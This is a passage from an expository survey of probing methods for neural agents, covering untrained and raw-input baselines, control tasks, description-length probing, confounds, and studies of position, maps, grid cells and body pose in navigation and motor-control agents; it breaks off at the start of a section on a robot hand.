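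With clear frames, ST-DIM scored 0.58 for agent localization. When Meng and colleagues trained it on clear frames and probed it on masked ones, the score fell to 0.26. Training on masked frames as well raised it to 0.52. The masked frames therefore still contained information about the player's position, even though a probe of the encoder trained on clear frames recovered little of it. An encoder trained on the labels with masked frames also scored only 0.26, so a supervised encoder's score isn't always an upper limit on what a probe can recover from a network.

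### Why an untrained network can reveal position

Imagine a screen with one row of four cells and a sprite in one of them. The screen is a list of four numbers, with a 1 where the sprite is and a 0 elsewhere. An untrained network multiplies this list by a random matrix, such as

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & -1 & 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 & 1 & -1 \\ 0 & 1 & 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

With the sprite in cell 1, the activations are the first column, (2, 1, 0, 0). With the sprite in cell 3, they are the third column, (0, 1, 2, 0). None of the four units seems to stand for position. But a linear probe with the weights (1, −1, 2, 1) gives

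$$2 - 1 = 1, \qquad -1 + 2 + 1 = 2, \qquad -1 + 4 = 3, \qquad 1 + 1 + 2 = 4$$

for the four columns in turn, which is exactly the sprite's cell.

This works for any invertible matrix. If $x$ is the screen, $p = (1, 2, 3, 4)$ lists the positions and $h = Mx$ are the activations, then the weights $w^\top = p^\top M^{-1}$ undo the scrambling:

$$w^\top h = p^\top M^{-1} M x = p^\top x.$$

A random square matrix is almost always invertible, so the probe recovers position perfectly even though the network has learned nothing. The probe does less well on the untrained Atari network because that network compresses 33,600 pixels into 256 units, applies nonlinear functions and also takes in everything else on the screen.

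The general rule behind the example is the data-processing inequality. Let $Y$ be a variable such as the agent's position, $X$ everything the network has received, and $H = t(X)$ the activations that it computes from $X$. Then

$$I(H; Y) \le I(X; Y),$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. In the example, both the screen and the activations hold two bits about position, enough to single out one of four cells. For an agent with memory, $X$ is the whole history of inputs, so the recurrent state can hold more about position than the current observation does, but never more than the history. Training can affect how much of this information the network keeps and how easy it is to read.

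### Comparing with untrained networks and raw observations

A comparison with an untrained network tests whether the architecture and the probe could have produced the score even if the network had not been trained. Yun and colleagues' sequence model passes this test easily, but the *Pong* agent fails it.

A probe can score higher on a trained network than on an untrained one even if training made the variable no easier to read than it was in the input. Suppose a probe for health scores 0.95 on a trained agent, 0.60 on an untrained one and 0.97 on the raw screen. The random weights made health harder to read, and training only kept it about as readable as it was on the screen. The raw-screen probe is needed to see this, and Bush and colleagues used such a baseline for their Sokoban agent.

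A linear probe can also score low on the raw screen but well on an untrained network. Whether the sprite is next to an apple in another cell of the four-cell screen depends on both positions together, so no weighted sum of the pixels gives the answer for every arrangement. A layer of random nonlinear units can combine the pixels in enough ways for a linear probe to succeed. If the probe scores 0.55 on the raw screen, 0.90 on the untrained network and 0.91 on the trained one, the computation that made the fact readable came almost entirely from the architecture.

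For an agent with memory, the raw baseline needs the observation history, or at least a long part of it. Otherwise the recurrent state gets credit for any fact missing from the current frame, even one that a probe could have read from the previous frame.

### Control labels and selectivity

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) ran their random-label test on ELMo, a network that processes English text. The real task was to predict each word's part of speech from 45 possible tags. For the control task, they assigned each word in the vocabulary a random tag and used it wherever the word appeared. A probe can then do well on new sentences only if it recognises each word and has memorised its tag. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

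A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5 points, so it learned arbitrary labels nearly as well as real ones. Hewitt and Liang note that a flexible enough probe with enough data can learn any task from activations that keep all the information in the input.

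For an agent in a maze, a comparable control would give every cell a random label. In the four-cell example, a linear probe can recover the arbitrary numbers 3, 1, 4, 2 as exactly as the true positions 1, 2, 3, 4, because it can fit each cell separately without relying on their order. Its selectivity is therefore zero. In an arena with many more cells than units, a linear probe can't memorise a random label for every cell. If it predicts real coordinates much better than scrambled ones, the activations must vary with position in an orderly way.

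Selectivity doesn't replace the untrained baseline. Hewitt and Liang ran an untrained version of ELMo's recurrent layers. A linear probe reached 96.3% accuracy on it and 96.6% on ELMo's second trained layer, which suggests that training achieved almost nothing. Selectivity separates them better, at 20.6 points for the untrained layers and 31.4 for the trained one. But *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, says high selectivity shows that the representation genuinely encodes the property. That is hard to reconcile with a selectivity of 20.6 from untrained layers, unless a representation can encode a property without having learned to.

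Low selectivity is also ambiguous. *Probing via Prompting* (2022), which gets its answers by prompting a language model, reached 74.48% on random tags. By Hewitt and Liang's measure, it would be the least selective of the methods compared, although the paper's other tests indicated the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that success on random labels can only come from the probe. Each word's random label still depends only on which word it is, and the activations may make the word easy to identify. Similarly, if an agent's activations clearly identify every cell, a probe will be able to learn random labels for the cells, but this does not suggest that the agent lacks information about position.

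For continuous variables, *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) shuffles the target values across all examples, repeats this ten times and reports

$$1 - \frac{\text{error on the real targets}}{\text{error on the shuffled targets}}.$$

Shuffling the coordinates is a weaker control, because it leaves the probe nothing systematic to memorise. On held-out data, a probe fitted to shuffled coordinates can do little better than predict their average. If the measure uses squared error, it is therefore close to R² and adds little to it.

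### How much work the probe has to do

Probes on two networks can reach the same final accuracy even when one network requires much more effort from its probe. In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) measure this effort in bits. They imagine a sender who has the activations and the labels, and who must transmit the labels in as short a message as possible to a receiver who has only the activations. The message can be short if the activations make the labels easy to predict, but its length also includes the bits needed to convey the probe.

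In one version, the online code, the sender transmits the labels in blocks. Both sides fit a probe on the blocks sent so far and use it to compress the next one. For $K$ possible labels, the total length is

$$L = t_1 \log_2 K - \sum_{i=1}^{S-1} \log_2 p_{\theta_i}\!\left(y_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}} \mid x_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\right),$$

where $t_i$ is the number of labels sent by the end of block $i$ and $p_{\theta_i}$ is the probe fitted on them.

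Suppose the labels are 1,000 positions in the four-cell world. Without a probe, each label takes 2 bits to encode. A probe on one network needs 100 examples before it assigns a probability of 0.95 to the right cell, after which each label takes 0.074 bits, for a total of about 267 bits. A probe on another network needs 800 examples to reach the same level, for a total of about 1,615 bits. The two probes reach the same final accuracy, but the first network holds position in a much simpler form.

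Voita and Titov applied the measure to the ELMo tags using a probe with two hidden layers. On the first recurrent layer, the probe scored 97.5% on real tags and 91.9% on random ones, but the message lengths were 85 and 470 kilobits. On the layer below, the probe was less accurate on real tags than on random ones, 93.7% against 96.3%, yet the real tags had a shorter message, 163 kilobits against 267. A study of agents could use the measure to compare trained and untrained networks when probes of both have near-maximum accuracy.

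A related measure puts the probe's limits into the definition of information. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, fix a family of predictors $\mathcal{V}$, such as all linear probes, and define

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X).$$

$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X)$ is the lowest average surprise that any predictor in the family $\mathcal{V}$ can achieve with access to $X$, where surprise is $-\log_2$ of the probability given to the true answer. $H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y)$ is the same quantity without access to $X$. If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible predictor, the difference $H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X)$ is ordinary mutual information.

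Computation can increase usable information, but not mutual information. An encrypted message contains as much information about the sender's plans as the decrypted text does, but a reader who cannot decrypt it can use only the decrypted text. *Data Checklist* (2024) explains that this does not violate the data-processing inequality because the computation only makes existing information more usable and creates no new information.

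A yes/no fact that is true half the time carries one bit of information. If a well-calibrated linear probe on the raw observations predicts the fact with 70% confidence on every frame, it can use 0.12 of that bit. If the same kind of probe on the network's activations predicts it with 90% confidence, it can use 0.53. A linear probe can therefore use 0.41 bits more from the activations than from the observations, though determining how much of that gain is due to training would require probing an untrained copy of the network. For coordinates, Xu and colleagues show that the information usable by linear regression equals R² times the variance. An ordinary R² therefore measures information relative to a particular kind of probe and can't be interpreted without specifying that kind.

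### When a probe reads something else

None of these comparisons prevents a probe from predicting position through another variable. Suppose an agent always starts at the same end of a corridor and moves forward about one cell per step for 20 steps. Its position at each step varies between episodes with a variance of 4. The step number has a variance of 33.25, so the total variance of position is 37.25. A probe that knows only the time gets an R² of

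$$\frac{33.25}{37.25} \approx 0.89.$$

An agent that counts steps but doesn't represent its location would give the same score. An untrained network might count less well, so the trained agent could also beat that baseline.

Now suppose that a probe on the activations reaches an R² of 0.95. Its squared error is 5% of 37.25, or 1.86, while time alone leaves an error of 4. The activations therefore explain about 53% of the variation that time can't.

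*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) deals with a similar problem in language models. Its probes predict whether patching a hidden state from a model's written-out reasoning into the model will succeed. Patching succeeds more often with earlier states, so a probe could score well by detecting only a state's position in the chain. One control gives all states at the same position a fixed random label, which a probe can learn only by recognising the position. Another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. The real probes beat the second control in all 50 cases at the layers examined in the main text, by an average of 0.284 AUROC in one model and 0.263 in the other.

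The second control applies directly to the corridor. At each time step, the researcher shuffles the true positions among all the episodes. A probe fitted to the shuffled positions can learn only where agents usually are at that step, so its score measures how well position can be predicted from the time step alone.

The goal is another likely confound. An agent that usually reaches its goal spends much of its time near it, so a probe can estimate the agent's position from information about the goal's position. Fitting a probe on the goal coordinates alone shows how large this effect is. Researchers can also vary the starting points and test the probe only when the agent is far from its goal. If the probe still predicts the agent's position accurately, it must be using something other than the goal.

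### What a failed linear probe shows

A low score is often as hard to interpret as a high one. The *Pong* agent evidently had enough information to win. A probe on ST-DIM scored 0.26 for the player's position, although the masked Atari frames still contained it. A linear probe also fails when a fact depends on a combination of units, as with wall colour and team membership in capture the flag.

A probe can fail because of its design alone, as *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* illustrates. The agent is GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight language model from OpenAI, which receives the whole grid as text and chooses one move at a time. On 11 by 11 grids, MLP probes reconstructed the map with 75.7% accuracy, while linear probes reached 39.1%. The researchers take the linear probes' lower accuracy as a sign that the model encodes the map nonlinearly.

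They used a single probe for all cells, however, and its input was the activations $h$ together with the coordinates $(x, y)$ of the cell in question. A linear probe of this kind gives each label $c$, such as "wall" or "open", the score

$$s_c = w_c^\top h + a_c x + b_c y + d_c.$$

The activations add the same amount to the linear probe's score for "wall" at every cell. Along a row, the difference between the scores for "wall" and "open" is a straight line in $x$, so it can change sign only once. But in the example grids given to the model, a typical row has a wall at each end and open space in between, which requires two changes. The probe would get part of such a row wrong even if the activations encoded the content of every cell linearly. A separate linear probe for each cell would be a fairer test.

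Linear probes predicted the distance to the goal, a single number, about as well as MLPs did. Their R² was 0.42 before the model's reasoning and 0.47 after it, compared with 0.40 and 0.36 for the MLPs, although the MLPs had somewhat smaller average errors. This is another reason not to take the 39.1% as evidence of nonlinear coding in general.

The MLP's success also needs a comparison, because the prompt contains the complete map, including a letter that marks the agent's cell. The study doesn't report results from probing an untrained copy of the model or the prompt itself. The MLP's accuracy fell from about 75% before the model's reasoning to 60% after it. A transformer can still attend to earlier parts of its input, so this drop doesn't necessarily mean that the model no longer had access to the map.

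The researchers also compared the decoded maps with the model's behaviour. Averaged over grid sizes, 82.5% of its moves were optimal on the decoded map, compared with about 87% on the true grid. Of the moves that were mistakes on the true grid, 57.9% were optimal on the decoded one. The researchers take this as a sign that many failures came from an inaccurate internal map. Some of that overlap could be chance, since an incorrect map will make some wrong moves look right, and scoring the moves on randomly displaced maps would show how much.

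Finally, the researchers replaced activations with those from a grid in which the agent or the goal had moved. Replacing them at one layer never changed the chosen move in 456 attempts, even at the positions where the probes had worked. Replacing all the tested grid information across every layer at once did change it. The model may still use the map, because the other layers had access to the original grid in the single-layer tests.

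## Position and movement in navigation agents

Unlike the language model, which had the complete map in its prompt, an agent that crosses a maze by sight receives only the view ahead, so if a probe can read the agent's position, the network is more likely to have computed it.

### Locating an agent in a familiar maze

Mirowski and colleagues compared several designs of maze agent. The simplest had no recurrent state, and another had one LSTM layer and received only images. The strongest had two LSTM layers, received its own velocity, last action and last reward as extra inputs, and was also trained on a side task such as predicting the depth of the scene. In every design, the linear position decoder read the last layer before the agent's outputs. The table gives the decoder's accuracy and then the agent's mean score over 100 test episodes.

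| Maze | No memory | One LSTM layer | Two LSTM layers, extra inputs, depth prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, fixed goal | 64.3%, 84 | 88.6%, 110 | 95.4%, 122 |
| Large, fixed goal | 55.6%, 111 | 80.4%, 155 | 94.0%, 202 |
| Small, moving goal | 51.8%, 64 | 51.1%, 66 | 85.5%, 91 |
| Large, moving goal | 30.0%, 77 | 33.4%, 51 | 72.4%, 109 |
| I-maze | 42.2%, 102 | 87.8%, 203 | 62.3%, 269 |

In the first four mazes, the design whose position could be read most accurately also scored highest. But much of that accuracy doesn't depend on memory. In the small maze with a fixed goal, position could be read with 64.3% accuracy from the agent without a recurrent state, and Mirowski and colleagues suggest that its image encoder had memorised the place. With a moving goal, adding one LSTM layer didn't clearly improve accuracy. The strongest design differs from the others in several ways, so we can't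 tell from the table whether its lead comes from the velocity input, the second layer or the depth task. The study also didn't include an untrained network for comparison.

The decoder's uncertainty over time is better evidence that the agent was working out its position. The researchers measured it as the entropy of the decoder's probabilities. In a maze with 50 locations, entropy is 5.6 bits if all 50 are equally likely, 1 bit if two equally likely locations remain, and zero if the decoder is certain. The uncertainty rose after each restart and then fell. If the decoder had relied on something constant within the episode, such as the goal's location, there would be no reason for its uncertainty to follow this pattern.

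### When exact position matters less

In the I-maze, an agent whose position can be read more accurately from its network does not necessarily play better. The maze has a central corridor with two arms at each end, and the goal is hidden in an alcove in one of the four arms. The goal stays there for the whole episode, so an agent that has found it once should go straight back after every restart.

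One two-layer agent, trained on depth prediction and on detecting returns to earlier spots, navigated better than a plain LSTM agent even though its position was harder to decode. The decoder located the two-layer agent with 68.5% accuracy and the plain agent with 87.8%, yet the two-layer agent scored 252 on the test episodes and the plain agent scored 203. The five best agents of each design averaged 266 for the two-layer design and 244 for the plain one. After first reaching the goal, the two-layer agent took 2.7 seconds on average to reach it again, compared with 3.2 for the plain agent.

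Mirowski and colleagues conjecture that the agent does not need its exact position because the maze is symmetric. Opposite branches look nearly identical, and the same sequence of turns leads to diagonally opposite arms. An agent can therefore use one routine for both arms of a diagonal pair, without its policy layer representing which half of the maze it is in. A t-SNE plot of the recurrent activations supports this. The plain LSTM agent's activations formed four clusters, one for each goal location, while the better agent's formed two, one for each diagonal pair.

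If the policy layer completely discarded the difference between the two halves, a decoder that found the right pair of matching locations would have to guess between them and would be right about half the time. The decoder's accuracy was 68.5%, which suggests that some of the difference survived. Checking whether its mistakes fall mostly on the matching location in the other half would test this directly. The decoder read only the second LSTM layer. Mirowski and colleagues think the first layer supplied the information about which goal was current, so position may have been easier to decode from the first layer.

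*Cognitive Maps in Language Models* (2025) also connects how well position can be read from a network to the task, comparing transformers trained on movement through a grid. In a model trained on foraging, a linear probe recovered grid coordinates with an R² of about 0.93 by the eighth layer. In the last two layers, the activations instead grouped locations by the moves they allow, and central locations merged into a single cluster. Models trained on shortest paths had no comparably clear map.

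When Simmons-Edler and colleagues removed the extra training that taught their foraging agents to output their own position, the agents performed worse in large arenas but not in small ones. The researchers attribute the drop to the agents' inability to predict where they were, which fits the idea that a forager needs to track its position only when it can wander far from familiar places. Since the extra training also changes what else the network learns, the experiment doesn't show that the agents navigate using the particular position signal that a decoder finds.

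### Decodable position without a map-like arrangement

A decoder can recover position even if the activations are not laid out like a map. In *Lessons from reinforcement learning for biological representations of space*, Muryy, Siddharth and colleagues (2019) examined a network by Zhu and colleagues. The network receives the agent's current view and a view of the target, and learns to move the agent until the two match. The agent moves in half-metre steps and quarter turns through simulated rooms, such as a bathroom with 45 possible camera locations.

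A nonlinear decoder could recover the camera's coordinates from the network's 512 features. But the distance between two feature vectors had a correlation of only 0.09 with the distance between the two locations in the bathroom. The correlation rose to 0.67 for pairs with the same target and viewing direction. The features clustered mainly by target, then by viewing direction, and only within those clusters by location, so two views from the same spot could have very different features if the agent was looking for different things.

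The researchers also averaged the features of two views and decoded a position from the result. If the code is map-like, this position should be about halfway between the two locations, and the error should grow with the distance between them. The error grew steadily with distance for a hand-built code based on the angles between visible points, but not for the network. A position probe's accuracy alone wouldn't reveal this difference.

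### What blind agents have to infer

The blind agents of Wijmans and colleagues could not recognise a place by its appearance, as the agents in these mazes and rooms often could. Each blind agent receives the goal's coordinates, its own position and heading relative to the start, its previous action, and a signal when it is close to the goal. It can move forward 0.25 metres, turn by 10 degrees, or stop. Its recurrent state consists of 3,072 numbers.

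The agent receives its present position as input, so probing for variables it doesn't receive is more informative. The simplest of these is whether the last step ended in a collision, which the linear probe described earlier detected with 98% accuracy. The researchers then refitted the probe with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero and kept the ten units with the largest weights. Those ten were enough for 96% accuracy. In a t-SNE plot, their activations formed four clusters, one for collisions, one for free forward steps and two for turns.

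The agent needs to remember only one step to detect a collision, but a weighted sum of its position readings isn't enough. A free step moves the agent 0.25 metres in the direction it faces, so the possible displacements form a circle. A blocked step ends inside the circle, and no weighted sum of the two coordinates separates the inside of a circle from its edge. Some nonlinear computation must therefore have produced the signal that the probe reads. Wijmans and colleagues compare the probe only with random guessing, so a network with random weights might do part of this computation.

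The agent's behaviour suggests that it uses information about collisions in some form. It spends most of an episode following walls, although it has no sensor for them and training rewards it for reaching the goal quickly. Agents trained in a single house with fixed coordinates instead memorised the shortest paths and didn't follow walls. They never reached the goal when moved to a new house.

### Past positions and forgotten detours

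The sensor reports only the agent's current position, so its earlier positions have to come from memory or guesswork. Wijmans and colleagues trained nonlinear decoders to predict the distance and direction to the agent's position up to 256 steps earlier. At 100 steps back, the error averaged 1.0 metre, compared with 3.2 metres for a control decoder that received the recurrent state from a different journey.

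This control removes all information about the current journey, including the present position and the goal, which the agent receives as inputs. Those inputs alone can help a decoder guess where the agent has been. Every journey starts at the origin, so if the agent is now 10 metres east of it, a decoder can guess that the agent was probably somewhere between the two points earlier, without any memory of the route. Testing a decoder that receives only the current inputs would show how much of the accuracy comes from such guesses.

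The decoders recovered the agent's position less accurately on detours than on the rest of the route. Wijmans and colleagues marked every stretch in 216 journeys where the agent left its route and came back in a rough loop. About 62% of the journeys had at least one such detour, and the detours averaged 101 steps. They conclude that the agent forgets detours and keeps what matters for reaching the goal. That is plausible, but the decoders could also do worse because detours are harder to guess. If a decoder fills gaps in the agent's memory with a typical direct route, it will make its largest errors on detours, even if the agent remembers every part of the journey equally well.

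Decoders for the future beat the control at ten steps ahead, but at longer range they tended to miss when the agent would have to turn back. The researchers point out that an agent trained to arrive quickly would not take a path it knew was a dead end.

### Maps decoded from memory

Wijmans and colleagues next asked whether the agent's memory holds the layout of the house. They trained a convolutional decoder to draw a floor plan from the final recurrent state, marking which places the agent could walk through. They scored it only within 2.5 metres of the agent's path, using intersection over union. Suppose 100 squares are free, and the decoder marks 80 as free and is right about 45 of them. The overlap is then

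$$\frac{45}{100 + 80 - 45} \approx 33\%.$$

The average over 5,000 journeys in new houses was 32.5%. As a control, the researchers led a network with random weights along the trained agent's path, and the same kind of decoder reached 12.5% on that network's memory. The comparison is fair because both networks followed the same route, though it is unclear whether the capture-the-flag study's comparison was equally fair. The difference shows that training made the layout much easier to recover.

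The decoder's predictions depend partly on what it learned from other houses, including that walls often come in pairs. When the agent had followed one wall, the decoder often drew a parallel wall that the agent had never touched, as in a corridor. Wijmans and colleagues therefore call the agent's memory necessary but not sufficient for the predictions. They use "map" broadly, for any spatial representation that supports behaviour such as taking shortcuts, and don't claim to have found the mechanism that neuroscientists associate with a cognitive map.

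### The memory transplant

Wijmans and colleagues tested whether an agent could find its way with the information in its memory, which a decoder's floor plan doesn't show, by passing one agent's memory to another. Agent A travels from a start S to a goal T in an unfamiliar house. The researchers then start agent B, which has the same architecture, with a copy of A's final recurrent state. They put B at S, facing the way A faced when it arrived at T, and give it the same goal. B learns from many such trials by reinforcement, and no training signal reaches A. The researchers then test the pair in houses that are new to both.

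They measure path efficiency, which for a single journey is

$$\text{success} \times \frac{d}{\max(d, l)},$$

where $d$ is the length of the shortest path, $l$ is the length of the path taken, and success is 1 or 0. A averaged 62.9% and B averaged 85.0%. An agent with a depth camera, trained on a larger set of houses, reached 83.0%.

Roughly 13 points of this 22-point gain come from what A had stored in its memory, judging by two controls. B started with an empty memory in one and with the memory of a random network led along A's path in the other. Both controls scored near 72%, about 13 points below the B that received A's memory.

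Some of the remaining 9 points come from the scoring. A's failures count as zero in its average, but the researchers tested B only where A had succeeded. Without its failures, A's average would be about 66%. B's starting direction may also help, because it is a clue to the side from which the goal can be reached.

B did equally well travelling from T back to S, so the memory is more than a list of moves to repeat. B also skipped many of A's detours. On journeys where A had been inefficient, B's path was on average 0.32 metres from the nearest point on A's path, or 0.55 metres on the way back. One forward step is 0.25 metres, so B evidently cut corners through places A hadn't visited, though these averages aren't evidence that it often took an entirely different route.

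In another version, the researchers switched off B's position and heading sensor and trained it with some extra reward for turning the right way. B had only A's memory and its own previous actions to go by, but it still often completed journeys of up to about 5 metres. This result comes closest to showing that an agent tracks its own position, because B had to update an estimate of where it was from its own movements, allowing for any collisions.

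The transplant shows that A's memory contains spatial information in a form that a network like A can learn to act on. B had to use that memory to make hundreds of successful moves, without being told which facts to extract. A probe can't show this, because it predicts a variable that the researchers have chosen.

But B, like a probe, was trained on A's memory, so it could have learned to use traces that have no effect on A's own choices. When Wijmans and colleagues shortened A's memory, they found that its performance kept improving until it could draw on about 1,000 steps, which shows that A depends on its past. Shortening the memory removes everything older than the cut-off, so the experiment can't show that A relies on the layout in particular. To settle that, researchers would need to change the layout information inside A and watch where A goes. A later section covers this kind of intervention.

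### Agents that can see

The same researchers found no clear evidence of maps in agents with a depth camera. They couldn't use the transplant because these agents already took nearly the shortest path, which left a second agent little room to improve. They relied on the floor-plan decoder instead, and its two scores gave conflicting results.

| Memory given to the decoder | Intersection over union | Class-balanced accuracy |
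|---|---|---|
| Trained sighted agent | 40.1% | 61.8% |
| Untrained network | 42.9% | 53.1% |

Class-balanced accuracy averages the accuracy on free squares and on blocked squares, so a decoder that gives every square the same label gets 50%. Overlap doesn't penalise that strategy as much. If 43% of the squares are free and the decoder marks every square as free, its overlap for free space is 43%. The untrained network's scores are close to what this strategy would produce, so its higher overlap may not mean that its memory held a better map. Even so, 61.8% is a weak result for the trained agent.

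Wijmans and colleagues conjecture that vision makes the task too easy for a detailed map to develop. An agent that sees the doorway doesn't need to remember the wall beside it. It might keep a sparser record, such as which rooms connect, and a floor-plan decoder would miss this. We therefore can't assume that agents with richer senses form the maps found in blind agents, even when both navigate well.

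### Units that resemble place cells and grid cells

Animal brains contain single cells whose activity depends on where the animal is or which way it faces, and several groups have looked for similar units in networks. In *Investigating Navigation Strategies in the Morris Water Maze through Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Liu and Borisyuk (2023) trained small agents to find a hidden platform in a simulated pool. They mapped each unit's average activity against the agent's location and against its heading. Agents with more direction-sensitive units swam straight to the platform more often. The same was true of agents with more location-sensitive units, but the relationship was weaker.

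The maps come from the agents' normal behaviour, which makes location and direction hard to separate. The platform is always in the south-east corner, so a skilled agent in the north-west usually faces south-east. A unit that responds only to that direction will look as if it responds to being in the north-west of the pool.

Grid cells have a more distinctive pattern, in which each cell is active at many places that together form a hexagonal lattice over the floor. Neuroscientists associate them with path integration, which means updating an estimate of position from one's own movements. *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?* (Dorrell and Whittington, 2026) reviews the attempts to reproduce grid cells in networks. In 2018, Cueva and Wei trained recurrent networks to turn a sequence of movements into coordinates and found units with grid-like patterns, though the grids were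 often square. In the same year, Banino and colleagues reported grid-like units in a layer of a larger navigation model.

These networks were trained directly on path integration, so it is not surprising that they encode position, but the form of the code affects what a probe can read. Take a corridor of 12 cells, numbered 0 to 11, and two groups of units. In the first group, three units take turns being active as the agent moves from cell to cell. In the second, four units do the same. The two active units together identify the cell uniquely. Yet the best linear regression on these seven units predicts the cell number with an R² of only 0.16, because each unit is active at several widely separated cells. A linear classifier with one output per cell, like the one used on the maze agents, makes no errors. For each cell, it adds the two units that belong to that cell, and both are active only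 when the agent is there. A network can therefore encode position perfectly even when a linear regression on coordinates gives a low R².

The main objection to the grid results is that the researchers' choices produced the grids. Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete tested this in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience* (2022). According to *Grid cells and their potential application in AI* (2022), they trained hundreds of networks, and most developed no grid cells. Grids appeared only with particular settings and a particular training target, the difference of Gaussians. This target trains each output unit to be active around one place and suppressed in a ring around it. As Dorrell and Whittington explain, such targets favour patterns that repeat at one spatial scale, and also requiring that activity never be negative turns those patterns into hexagonal grids.

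Supporters of the original results replied, and the critics answered with two more papers. Dorrell and Whittington don't think the need for particular settings invalidates the results, since a brain could have those settings. They think the choice of target is a more serious problem, because a plain Gaussian fits real place cells better and many targets that are more realistic produce no grids. They also report a concern that the units of Banino and colleagues are no more grid-like than smoothed random noise.

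Later networks have provided more evidence that grids can arise without those targets. In 2023, Schaeffer's own group obtained several sets of grid units by training a network to form a compact code that separates locations and supports path integration. Dorrell and Whittington conclude that networks reliably learn grids if they must integrate their path, encode position and keep their activity low and non-negative, although the exact conditions remain unclear.

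Li, Deng and Wang (2020), in *Grid Cells Are Ubiquitous in Neural Networks*, reported grid-like behaviour in feedforward networks trained on tasks unrelated to space. They take this as evidence that grid coding is useful in general, but it also means that grid-like units in an agent don't show that the agent is tracking its position.

Even in networks that path-integrate, the grid units do not necessarily track position. Dorrell and Whittington describe two studies of standard recurrent networks in which a different population of units, active in parallel bands across the floor, appeared to update the position. The networks could integrate their path without the grid units, although those units looked most like the brain's position code. Chu and colleagues propose that the band units handle movement along separate directions, and that the grids form from them because the training target rewards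 a grid-like output.

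## Body pose and body properties in motor-control policies

A navigation agent's main self-variables are its position and heading. A motor-control policy, which sends commands to the joints of a simulated or real body, also has to deal with the body's pose (the current position of its limbs) and with lasting properties such as the load it carries, the strength of its motors or a seized joint.

Sensors usually measure a robot's pose. Those at the joints measure angles and speeds, and roboticists call these readings proprioception. Most robots have no sensor for payload or motor wear, so a policy can only infer these from how the body responds to commands. Suppose a policy commands a knee to bend by 10 degrees, and the knee bends the full 10 without a load but only 7 with one. Detecting the load requires comparing the final angle with the command. Decoding the payload from the network is therefore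 a stronger finding than decoding a joint angle, which the network may have just copied from its input.

### Pose in the virtual rodent

In *Deep neuroethology of a virtual rodent*, Merel, Aldarondo and colleagues (2019) built a simulated rat with 38 controllable degrees of freedom and trained one network to move it in four tasks, such as jumping over gaps and tapping a ball twice with a set pause between taps. The network receives camera images, joint angles and speeds, the positions of the paws relative to the pelvis, and signals for touch and balance. These inputs feed an LSTM core, which learns to estimate future reward. One to three more LSTM layers, the policy layers, choose the movements using the core's output and the body readings, which they also receive directly.

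The researchers did not fit probes for joint angles. They used representational similarity analysis, which tests whether moments that are alike in behaviour are also alike in the network's activity. They described the rat's behaviour with eight sets of features, including joint angles, posture, forces, and movement at fast and slow timescales. For each set, they sorted all moments into 50 clusters and averaged the network's activity within each one. This gives two 50-by-50 tables, $K$ for the similarity of the activity between each pair of clusters and $L$ for the similarity of the features. Their score, centered kernel alignment (CKA), measures how well the tables match:

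$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{ij} K_{ij} L_{ij}}{\lVert K \rVert_F \, \lVert L \rVert_F}.$$

It is 1 if the tables have the same pattern and 0 if they have nothing in common.

Activity in both the core and the policy layers matched posture and behaviour better than it matched the forces on the joints. The policy layers matched fast movements (5 to 25 Hz) more closely than the core did, while the core matched slow movements better than fast ones. When the rat used the same behaviour in two tasks, the policy layers tended to have similar activity in both, but the core did not.

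Pose is an input to this network, while the forces result from its output, so a network that mostly passed its inputs along might also match pose better than force. Running an untrained network through the same episodes would have tested this.

Merel and colleagues also report that even the policy layers did not show strong explicit encoding of movement or forces. This doesn't mean that a probe would fail to find them, because CKA gives most weight to whatever varies most in the activity. Suppose the activity has two uncorrelated components, one that follows posture and another, three times as large, that follows something else. A linear probe recovers posture perfectly, but the CKA with posture is only

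$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{3^4 + 1}} \approx 0.11.$$

Since joint angles enter the policy layers directly, a linear probe could probably read many of them there.

In the ball-tapping task, the researchers also picked the units whose activity changed most during a particular movement, such as a spinning jump, and held them at their average values. Fixing 64 units in the last policy layer disrupted the jump, while fixing core units left the jump intact but sometimes made it miss its target. This supports a division of labour between the layers, although 64 units is half of a policy layer, and the experiment did not specifically alter a posture signal.

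Aldarondo, Merel and colleagues (2024), in *A virtual rodent predicts the structure of neural activity across behaviours*, trained a virtual rodent to imitate the recorded movements of real rats. They then compared its network with neurons in the rats' motor cortex and sensorimotor striatum, two regions that help control movement. The network's activity predicted the neurons' activity better than any feature of the rats' movements did. The researchers consider this consistent with both regions computing inverse dynamics, the commands needed to produce a desired movement. The result also suggests that the network's activity is more than a copy of the pose, because if it were only a copy, the pose should have predicted the neurons' activity about as well. But a good match between the network and the brain doesn't identify which facts about the body either of them encodes.

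In *Author Correction*, Aldarondo, Merel and colleagues (2025) fixed a software bug that had wrongly excluded many neurons from the analysis. The reanalysis included 2,654 neurons in the striatum instead of 1,249, and 1,177 in the motor cortex instead of 843. The conclusions did not change.

### Physical properties in the memory of a robot hand

In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, OpenAI's robotics team (2019) probed two policies with LSTM memory that control a human-like hand. One policy turned a block to a requested orientation, and the other manipulated a Rubik's cube. The team probed for properties that the policies had to infer, because the physics of their training simulations varied between episodes and the policies weren't told the values.

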